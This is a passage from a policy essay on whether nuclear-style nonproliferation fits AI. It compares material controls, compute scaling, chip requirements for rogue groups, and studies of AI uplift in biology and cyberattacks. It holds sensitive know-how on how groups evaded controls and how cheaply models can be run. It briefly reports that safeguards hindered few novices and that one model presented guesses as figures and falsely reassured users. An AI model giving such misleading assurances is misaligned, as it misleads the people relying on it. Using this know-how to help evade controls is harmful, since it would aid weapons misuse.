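Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a terrorist group getting past controls on materials. The Australia Group had already coordinated export rules on chemical precursors for years when the cult began making sarin. But Aum bought its chemicals inside Japan through front companies, so no export official had any reason to examine the orders. Japan banned the production and possession of sarin only in April 1995, a month after the cult's attack on the Tokyo subway.

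The cult also spent heavily on a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. In January 1995, after a newspaper reported traces of sarin near its compound, Aum destroyed most of its stock, but a member kept a small amount of precursor. The cult used that to make the impure sarin for the subway attack. Its production problems probably saved many lives, but a supply control that lets small amounts through would not have prevented the attack.

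Aum's biological work failed partly because it lacked the right material. In 1993 members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. Scientists later found that the cult had used a harmless strain meant for animal vaccines. With advice from an AI, Aum might have caught the mistake, but it would still have had to obtain a dangerous strain.

In 1995, controls on germs were loose enough that Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio, could order plague bacteria by mail from an American supplier using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. Congress responded with a law regulating such transfers. But checks on customers do little to stop people who already have access. The FBI attributed the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, to a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

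### Chips and weights beside the older materials

Germs belong in the comparison because, unlike uranium, they multiply. A thief needs only one vial, and the owner may never miss it.

| Feature | Highly enriched uranium | Chemical precursors | Dangerous pathogens | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | High | Low for many | Varies; many occur in nature | High for the newest | None after publication |
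| Detectability in transit | Radioactive, though shielding helps to hide it | Chemical tests | Very low | Physical search | Very low |
| Ease of copying | Impossible | Requires chemical production | Grows in culture | Requires an advanced factory | A few commands |
| Civilian use | Narrow | Wide | Research and vaccines | Very wide | Very wide |
| Producers | A few states | Many firms | Many laboratories hold stocks | A few firms | Dozens of developers |
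| Smallest useful amount | Tens of kilograms | Kilograms | One vial | One server to run a model; thousands to train one | One copy |

Two articles argue that these differences defeat the comparison. Horowitz and Kahn (2025) make the broader case in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, the magazine that Hendrycks edits. Klyman and Piliero (2024) accept in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, that bombs and AI models both need finite physical inputs, but they think the important similarities end there.

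### A technology with many uses

Nuclear technology has few uses, and the most important in world politics is the bomb. Horowitz and Kahn point out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, while AI has applications in nearly every industry. They take seriously the risk that models could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, but call that risk uncertain. They add that training more physics PhDs would also make such weapons easier to acquire, but "we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons".

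Britain requires many foreign postgraduates to obtain security clearance before they study certain subjects with military uses. It checks these students but leaves the subjects open to everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues want AI companies to treat requests for help with dangerous biology in roughly the same way.

Klyman and Piliero refine the point about generality by arguing that AI lacks the line that separates peaceful nuclear energy from weapons work. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel to extract plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, designed to keep them on the peaceful side of that line. A model that helps chemists find drugs, however, could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and it has no separate "mode" for each use. An inspector can't tell what a thousand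 H100s are for just by finding them, whereas undeclared uranium at 90% enrichment is good reason for alarm.

The line between peaceful and military nuclear work is not perfectly sharp. As Robichaud notes, the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets states enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for peaceful purposes, so a state can obey it and stop just short of a weapon. Chemical controls have never had a clear line, because thiodiglycol can be used to make either ink or mustard gas. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the view that the Chemical Weapons Convention's attention to precursors is a strong analogy for controls on compute. Officials can license chips as they license precursors, but then someone has to judge every buyer, and Aum's front companies show how that can go wrong.

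### Keeping buyers out

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI lacks an "excludable" input, meaning one that its owners can keep from others. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are the nearest equivalent, because so few firms can make them. TSMC, for instance, depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. But Horowitz and Kahn expect this concentration to be temporary. Smugglers have moved large numbers of chips to China, Chinese firms have strong incentives to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. They think an export control only delays a country's competitors until they find a substitute.

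Uranium is about as common in the earth's crust as tin, and more than a dozen countries mine it. Weapons-grade uranium is scarce because it has to be enriched, which is an industrial process, like chipmaking. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for international controls, likens AI training to enrichment, with chips as the hard-to-produce input that governments might regulate. The supply chain for chips is narrower than the one for enriched uranium, because no nuclear supplier has a position quite like that of ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines used to produce the most advanced chips.

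The prediction about substitutes is more convincing for China than for terrorists. China may eventually make its own advanced chips, but a terrorist group can't build a chip factory. It could still buy chips from someone who has one, so as Chinese production grows, a control that excludes China will do less to keep chips from rogue actors, even if it still slows China down.

Unlike uranium, chips are designed by people, so manufacturers can build in locks, as Hendrycks and colleagues point out. A chip could estimate its position from the delay of signals sent to known landmarks, accurately enough to detect that it was in the wrong country, and then switch itself off. It could regularly require a new cryptographic authorisation, so that a stolen chip could be disabled like a stolen iPhone. It could also refuse to connect to chips outside an approved list, so that smugglers could not assemble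 a large cluster.

Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for locks on chips. Klyman and Piliero recall that the United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead. Each side was safer if the other's weapons had them. Chip locks would be harder to rely on, because the person they are meant to stop may have months to tamper with the chip. Many older chips would never have them. A limit on connecting chips also would not stop someone from running a downloaded model on a single server.

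Hendrycks and colleagues accept that locks on AI chips would be imperfect. They want to reduce the number of smuggled chips that still work and make smuggling more expensive. This answers much of the case against controls, since nuclear controls also failed to stop Pakistan but made its programme slower and more costly. Horowitz and Kahn agree that controls can provide time, and ask what governments would do with it. Controls would delay the danger without reducing it unless governments used the time to prepare, for example by stockpiling protective equipment and speeding up vaccine production against biological weapons.

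None of this deals with published weights. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that open models slightly behind the frontier may be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, in which case few people would need a large stock of controlled chips. There are also many possible sources. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. The nuclear regime has never had to deal with dozens of private firms that could each give away a working product.

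### Gradual and sudden value

A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and having even a crude, old one changes how other states treat it. Horowitz and Kahn contrast this with AI, whose value rises gradually with performance, as with engines or aircraft carriers. They allow that superintelligence might create a sudden advantage but regard the idea as unproven. If they are right, there is no single threshold that a nonproliferation policy could keep a country from crossing, and having slightly worse chips puts a country at only a slight disadvantage.

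This is persuasive for competition between states, but a terrorist doesn't need a better model than anyone else has. Even if models improve gradually, one may at some point become good enough to guide a novice through work that trained people previously failed at. The proposed ban on virologist-level weights is based on the assumption that such a point exists. An old model that had passed it would stay dangerous, like an old bomb, until defences improved, which would probably take longest in biology and infrastructure.

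The threshold for AI would be a level of ability in the model, and no particular number of chips corresponds to it the way 25 kilograms of uranium-235 corresponds to a bomb.

### Rules for behaviour

Both articles prefer other models for governing AI. Horowitz and Kahn favour standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. Klyman and Piliero favour agreements that limit conduct, such as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such arrangements suit airlines and navies, which have something to lose by breaking the rules, but they would not have restrained Aum.

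Klyman and Piliero also want companies to assess a model's risks in secure facilities before releasing it, as laboratories do for experiments on lethal pathogens. This could help with rogue actors because it happens before the model is published. They see the Biological Weapons Convention as another possible template, but note that no global agency carries out inspections or enforces it. The convention is a poor guide to restraining a government that wants to cheat, because the Soviet Union joined it and then ran an enormous secret germ-weapons programme for years.

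### Where the comparison holds

The comparison between chips and uranium holds for training, which takes thousands of chips, a scarce product that governments can count and license. It fails for a single server, which is too small to stand out and gives off no radiation for a border guard to detect. Chemical precursors are a better comparison overall, partly because controls on them also miss small quantities. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a plant must declare the precursor thiodiglycol only if it makes, processes or uses more than a tonne in a year. A similar threshold for chips would exempt most businesses, but probably also a small terrorist group.

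Unpublished weights are more like a dangerous pathogen in a freezer. The owner has to vet the few people with access and assume that one unnoticed copy is as bad as losing everything. Biological laboratories have decades of experience with this, including some failures. Published weights have no good precedent in weapons control, and Hatz notes that nuclear history contains no direct parallel to their release. The closest comparison is a leaked bomb design, which is of little use to anyone without the uranium. Someone who downloads a model needs only a computer to run it, so a control like the one on uranium, the most important material control in nuclear history, would restrict almost nothing once weights are published.

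## How far compute limits capability

The comparison between chips and uranium depends on premise 3, the claim that compute determines what an AI system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues support it with scaling laws, which they say have held over fifteen orders of magnitude of compute. They also cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence about how companies build better models, but weaker evidence about what a group without chips can do.

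### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula that relates a model's error to the size of its training run. Researchers train a series of models of increasing size, measure how badly each one predicts text it has not seen, and fit a curve to the results. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, give a common form:

L(C) = c / C<sup>γ</sup> + h

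L is the error, C is the training compute, and c, γ and h are constants that researchers estimate from the runs. The constant h is the error that would remain however much compute was used, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term shrinks slowly as compute grows. If γ is 0.05, for example, ten times the compute reduces this term by about 11%, and the next 11% takes another tenfold increase. This helps explain why frontier training has become so expensive. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

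Predicting text well is not in itself dangerous. Scores on particular tasks tend to follow an S-shaped curve as compute grows. They start near zero for small models, then climb steeply and level off. A small model may therefore almost completely lack a skill that a much larger one has, even though error in predicting text falls smoothly between the two sizes. If guiding a novice through laboratory work follows this curve, more compute first makes it possible and later improves it little.

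### The 95% correlation

The figure comes from *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study co-written by Hendrycks of whether tests of AI safety measure anything besides general ability. The researchers collected the scores of 27 base models (models not yet tuned to act as chatbots) on a dozen tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They combined these into one capabilities score, weighting the tests so that the combined scores varied as much as possible across models. They then estimated each model's training compute as six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Ranking the models by compute gave almost the same order as ranking them by capability, with a rank correlation of 96.5%.

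Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern on WMDP, a multiple-choice test that serves as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, including knowledge relevant to weapons. Chat models trained with more compute tended to score higher, with correlations of about 91% in biology, 83% in chemistry and 86% in computer security. This supports the premise more directly than the headline figure does, although carrying out an attack takes more than answering questions.

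A rank correlation measures only how closely two orderings agree, so it doesn't identify an amount of compute below which a capability is out of reach. Some models also score higher than others that used more compute. The chat version of DeepSeek 67B scored slightly higher than that of Falcon 180B, although by the researchers' formula the DeepSeek model used about a fifth of the compute. The two models came out within three months of each other in late 2023.

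Ruan and colleagues, the other source that Hendrycks and colleagues cite, compared 77 base models from 21 families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built in much the same way. Within a family, capability rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of compute. But families differed widely in how efficiently they turned compute into capability, so two developers with the same chips could end up with models of quite different capability.

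The larger difficulty is that anyone could download all 27 of the base models behind the 96.5% figure. A group with no training chips could have had the best of them for the price of a machine to run it on. The correlation is based on the compute the developer used to train each model. That training happens only once, and every later copy benefits from it, whereas each uranium bomb needs its own uranium.

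### Algorithmic efficiency

Even for a group that has to train its own model, the correlation between compute and capability holds only for a given moment. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute, rises as researchers find better network designs, training methods and data, so the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives an early example. The cost of training a program to label a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, partly because chips also became cheaper.

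For language models, nobody knows the rate at all precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts it at two to six times a year, relying on a study from 2024. Anson Ho reviewed the newer estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay of February 2026 for a research group that measures trends in AI. His best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between twofold and fiftyfold. At the high end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a rate at which the requirement halves every two months. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, studies how governments could restrain AI development.)

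The usual method is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and fit a line through those few points. A single odd pair of models can badly distort the result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, did about as well on tests, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. Taken literally, that is a fivefold gain in compute efficiency every month, or more than 200 million-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried several methods on the same data and also found a very wide range of estimates. Epoch AI gets a more modest estimate, a gain of two to five times a year, from a simpler comparison. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does much better on a broad test of knowledge.

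A small group might gain less from better algorithms than the measured rate suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) experimentally compares the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. If the advantage keeps growing with scale, much of what looks like yearly progress comes from large developers making their training runs larger, and a group stuck at a small scale misses most of it. But the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the paper extrapolates the result to runs 100,000 times larger.

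Better data probably explains much of the rest, and some of that data comes from other models. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation helps a group with few chips if it can get enough outputs from another developer's better model.

### The access effect and the performance effect

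Pilz and colleagues built a simple model of who gains as AI training becomes more efficient. A developer invests a sum i in training and gets a model of performance p, so that p = f(i). The function f improves every year because chips do more operations per dollar and algorithms need fewer operations. A fixed level of performance therefore costs less over time, which lets more people reach it (the access effect). A fixed sum also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders move further ahead (the performance effect).

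Suppose that a capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. A large company can afford 10<sup>27</sup>, a smaller one 10<sup>25</sup> and a university group 10<sup>22</sup>. If the requirement falls threefold a year, the smaller company can build it in about two years and the university group in a little over eight. If it falls tenfold a year, the smaller company takes one year and the university group four. By then the large company has a more capable system, particularly if it has also been increasing its budget.

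The performance effect is a reason to expect chip controls to work in competition between the United States and China, since each country cares about its position relative to the other. It is less reassuring about terrorism, because a group that wants one particular capability gains from the access effect no matter how far ahead the leaders are.

Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest developers' models and to spread later. In the meantime, those developers can use their better models for defence. Pilz and colleagues are less hopeful about biology, because a very capable protein model might still fail to find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one. They also describe performance ceilings, where followers catch up because a task leaves little room for improvement. Explaining a known laboratory method to a beginner may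 well be such a task.

### Training on 758 chips

Training a model with 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 758 H100s illustrates the delays involved. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access begins to apply at that number of chips. GPT-4, in 2023, was the first model to pass 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If the largest runs grew fivefold a year from there, those of 2026 would be above 10<sup>27</sup>, so a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> would be somewhat behind the frontier.

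The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic, which many developers use for training and at which an H100 reaches about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. It also assumes that the chips run at 40% of that speed and never break down:

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 758 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (3.0 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> seconds, or about ten and a half years

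Training entirely in 8-bit arithmetic would halve the time. Large runs often take up to 90 days, according to a comment on *Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, so on today's methods the group is far out of the running. If the compute requirement falls threefold a year, however, it is 27 times smaller after three years, and the same chips finish in under five months. The result depends heavily on the rate:

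| Yearly fall in compute needed | Where the rate comes from | Time on 758 H100s, starting three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's range | 16 months |
| 3× | Rate in the worked example | Just under 5 months |
| 6× | High end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 18 days |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 4 days |
| 60× | MIRI | 26 minutes |

The last row is hard to believe, and is a reason to doubt that anyone can extend the highest estimates over several years.

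A group facing a training run of ten and a half years would finish sooner if it waited for better methods. If those methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, the quickest plan is to wait a little over two years and then train for about eleven months, which produces the model after roughly three years and two months. On these assumptions, limiting a group to 758 chips delays it by about three years.

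The assumptions favour the group. It would need suitable training data, engineers who can keep hundreds of chips working together, and the new methods. Leading companies increasingly keep these methods secret, and others get them through leaks, departing staff or independent discovery. A group without the data, engineers or methods would take longer or fail.

Specialised models take much less compute to train. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only 10<sup>20</sup> operations. At the speed assumed above, a single H100 would perform that many in about three days. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools for biological design could help someone develop a weapon.

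### Running on ten chips

Running a finished model takes far less equipment. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a good test because it is one of the largest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, another word for weights, according to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*. Stored at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, they take up

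2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes

An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill ten chips. The text being processed also takes up memory, and servers usually hold eight chips, so an operator would probably use two servers. Their sixteen chips are about 2% of the 758-chip threshold. The example assumes the model still works well at 4 bits per weight, although storing weights less precisely can reduce quality somewhat.

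Older or smaller models need less compute. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single high-end gaming card costing under $2,500 could run open models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. On a test of graduate-level science questions, for example, a model from the Korean company LG with 32 billion weights scored 74% in July 2025. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1, then among the best models, had scored 75%. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer.

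Better software has brought much of this improvement to machines that people already own. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracks the best open-weight model that fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. Between May 2024 and May 2026, its score on a general index of AI ability rose from 10 to 47, while the laptop's maximum memory stayed the same. A freeze on sales of new chips would not have stopped this rise.

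Barnett concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because containing one afterwards would mean monitoring even small clusters of chips.

### Copies and working time

Defenders of chip controls can reply that compute matters after training as well. It determines how many copies of a model someone can run and how long each copy can work on a problem. Hendrycks and colleagues make the first point about national economies, where they expect power to depend on the number of chips available to run AI systems as well as on how capable the systems are. If one copy of Kimi K3 takes sixteen H200s, a data centre with 100,000 of them can hold 6,250 copies, and a group with two servers can hold one. (Each copy can usually handle several tasks at once, so neither number is a limit on tasks.)

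Working time matters because many recent models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and tend to do better when they can write more. A group with few chips may therefore get worse results on hard problems than a large company with the same weights. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only after a very large amount of this reasoning, perhaps only big clusters could run it, and governments could watch those clusters.

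The reply is fairly convincing for states, because an intelligence service that wants to search thousands of networks for weaknesses, or automate much of its own research, needs many copies. It is less convincing for a single attack. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British government finding from March 2026 that one full attempt by a model to break into a simulated company network cost about £65. In biology, the slow part is the laboratory work, and one copy can answer questions much faster than anyone can act on the answers. Running costs are also falling. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of reaching a given test score drops by a factor of five to ten each year, so a fixed budget buys more and more working time.

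### What chip denial can do against each adversary

Denying chips to a large state programme can preserve a lead over it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't make up the difference. Clever researchers and copied ideas help both sides. Distillation favours the follower, but it probably narrows a tenfold gap by only a factor of several, and it works less well for smaller models. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 80% on a mathematics competition, a version with 32 billion weights scored 73% and one with 1.5 billion scored 29%. The lead lasts only as long as the chip shortage, which for China depends partly on its own chip production. And a state slightly behind the frontier still has very capable models.

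The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, who think most other countries can realistically run advanced models but not train them at the leaders' pace. Cost alone would keep North Korea from the frontier, with or without export controls. The controls can limit how many copies of a model its hackers run. If it has several hundred chips, they can also delay its training of an older class of model, perhaps by a few years. Several hundred chips are a tiny share of the trade. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of Google's TPUs alone were equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026.

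Chip controls limit terrorist groups least, since such groups were unlikely to train a frontier model anyway. If a group can download or steal a dangerous model, it needs sixteen data-centre chips to run one of the largest, or perhaps a gaming card to run a smaller one. Sixteen chips are about 1/220,000 of the H100s and H200s that IFP estimated were in use at the end of 2025. Controls might force the group to accept a weaker model or slower answers, which could make some attacks fail, but they could not reliably stop it from running a model at all.

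## Experiments on whether AI models help with weapons and cyberattacks

A group that can run a capable model gains from it only if the model helps with work the group couldn't otherwise do. Premise 1 is that it will. Researchers call this help "uplift", which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the tools they would have anyway, such as search engines, textbooks and YouTube. If 10% of people succeed with the internet alone and 15% succeed with the internet and a model, the uplift is a factor of 1.5, however impressive the model's answers look.

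The most direct experiment would be to ask novices to make a real weapon, which would be unethical. Researchers instead use substitutes, ranging from written questions to laboratory work on harmless organisms. Substitutes closer to the real work cost more, so there are many written tests and very few laboratory trials.

### Tests against expert virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test consists of practical problems from virus research, some with images. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed it with Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must pick every true one. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so guessing rarely works. The experts who set the human baseline averaged about 22%, with 15 to 30 minutes for each question and permission to consult anything except AI models and colleagues.

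*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model in 2025 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test, even in their own specialities. Newer models also score far above the experts. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, publishes a "system card" with each release, describing the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. The September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a score of 58%. Two slightly older Claude models scored 59% and 55%, but their order was reversed on the previous version of the test, so gaps of a few points mean little.

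A high score shows that the model has knowledge few virologists have, but not that a novice could use it. Experts write the questions and include the right details and technical terms. A beginner whose cell culture is dying has to work out which details matter, describe them, and judge whether the answer makes sense.

### Novices with a model at the desk

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could access this knowledge. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions, alternating between tasks with and without AI models. Another 47 people with scientific backgrounds and programming skills did longer coding tasks, either with or without models. Everyone could search the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

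On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, which was higher than the experts' score. Over all the tasks, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to just over 17% with it, which is roughly three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds rather than percentages.

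The models often did better alone than with a novice using them. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that giving participants the main published paper removed most of its advantage. If so, part of what a model offers is finding the right literature, which a patient person can also do. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers accidentally left out part of the task's instructions.

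Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI did not indicate any difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This is a loose measure because it includes people who didn't mention the subject, but it still suggests that in mid-2025 the safeguards on hosted models hindered few people doing sensitive biology.

### Planning exercises

In Anthropic's planning exercises, specialists in biological and chemical defence work through catastrophic scenarios with a model. For Mythos 5.1, they generally used an earlier version without training to refuse harmful requests. They rated its help from 0, for nothing beyond a textbook or simple web search, to 4, for insights that few experts in the world could provide. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable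 specialist, and a third gave it 0. No expert has yet given one of Anthropic's models a 4.

Specialists are poor stand-ins for terrorists because they notice the model's mistakes. Reviewers found that Mythos 5.1 made errors of a factor of ten and presented guesses as figures. It also reassured users that practical obstacles didn't matter, until someone challenged it. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others carried them into their plans. A novice might therefore receive more information than an expert needs and still produce a plan that fails.

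Anthropic judges the results against two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the scarce specialists needed to develop a new type. As a precaution, Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having crossed the lower threshold, but it concludes that the model hasn't crossed the higher one. Premise 1 requires only that models cross the lower threshold, since a known pathogen would do enough harm.

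In another exercise, five biologists with doctorates, each working with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the five teams had a plant-disease specialist, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which two. Seven of the nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the AI model.

Anthropic ran similar exercises for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the system card's estimate that people without the model would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' work. The equivalent estimate for the slightly older Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic again decided that the model had not crossed the higher threshold. thezvi agrees, but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what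 score would have changed its decision.

The 15-day estimate is an opinion about what would have happened without the model. Measuring that would require a second group doing the same work without AI.

### Novices in the laboratory

The largest public trial with novices took place in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, which had no authority over the trial's design.

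Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Together, the tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them which materials to choose. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

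The partial results favour AI somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues divided the work after the first task into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group completed the step. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no effect but makes a fivefold effect from these models very unlikely.

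The trial is good evidence against AI having a dramatic effect on the main measure, but it could easily have missed a smaller one. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group to finish, and fewer than 7% did. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of finishing.

### Why the desk and the laboratory disagree

Differences between the models can't explain much of the disagreement. Both studies took place around mid-2025 and gave people models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In the table, the written and coding results are average scores, and the laboratory results are the share of people who succeeded.

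| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| A DNA-related coding task (Zhang and colleagues) | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Long virology task, main paper provided (Zhang and colleagues) | 58.2% | 53.4% |
| Growing cells in the laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
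| All three central laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The obvious explanation is tacit knowledge, the skills people pick up by watching and practising. A video can show sterile technique rather than just describe it as a model does, and participants in both groups of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second week and the eighth, participants with AI became less confident in their models, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

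Growing cells takes a good deal of tacit knowledge, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without a teacher, so tacit knowledge doesn't explain everything. Assembling DNA was harder. It required people to analyse genetic sequences and choose the right fragments and reagents, and the models often got these wrong. Those errors came from gaps in the models' knowledge, which later models may not have. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched the best of 57 human specialists on a different task, designing RNA sequences and predicting how well they work. Repeating the laboratory trial with late-2026 models might therefore produce different results, although people would still have to do the work by hand.

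How people used the models may also have mattered. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

In the laboratory trial, the companies switched off the filters that normally block dangerous biology, so participants had roughly the access of someone running a stolen or downloaded model with its safeguards removed. But the trial was easier than real life because Hong and colleagues supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and simplified some of the tasks. They also didn't test whether AI would help anyone obtain a dangerous strain, which Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

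### Attacks on simulated networks

A model can carry out much of a cyberattack itself, so testers can evaluate it without recruiting novices to use it. They build a simulated computer network, give the model initial access and a goal, and count how many steps of the attack it completes.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber-defence agency, reported on 30 March 2026 that the best public models had gone in eighteen months from almost no progress on a simulated attack against a company to completing more than half of it. Woodward and Rogoyski, who summarise the findings, add that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps as the best model eighteen months earlier. No public model completed the whole attack, and the models did badly at analysing unfamiliar software and managing several processes at once. The NCSC also found their activity fairly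 easy to detect.

Eight days after the NCSC published this, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected organisations. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the government, describes the model as a step up over earlier frontier models. It was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company, according to Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*. A newer version then succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the newer version also completed a seven-step attack on a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. The industrial attack is closer to the attacks on power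 and water that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. AISI warns that later versions of the same model can also change its estimates, so a test result may be out of date before the developer releases a model with a new name.

### The test of Kimi K3

A rogue actor can get an open-weight model more easily than a restricted one, so tests of open models are more relevant to nonproliferation. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. The model's developer, Moonshot AI, released the weights afterwards, according to TechInformed.

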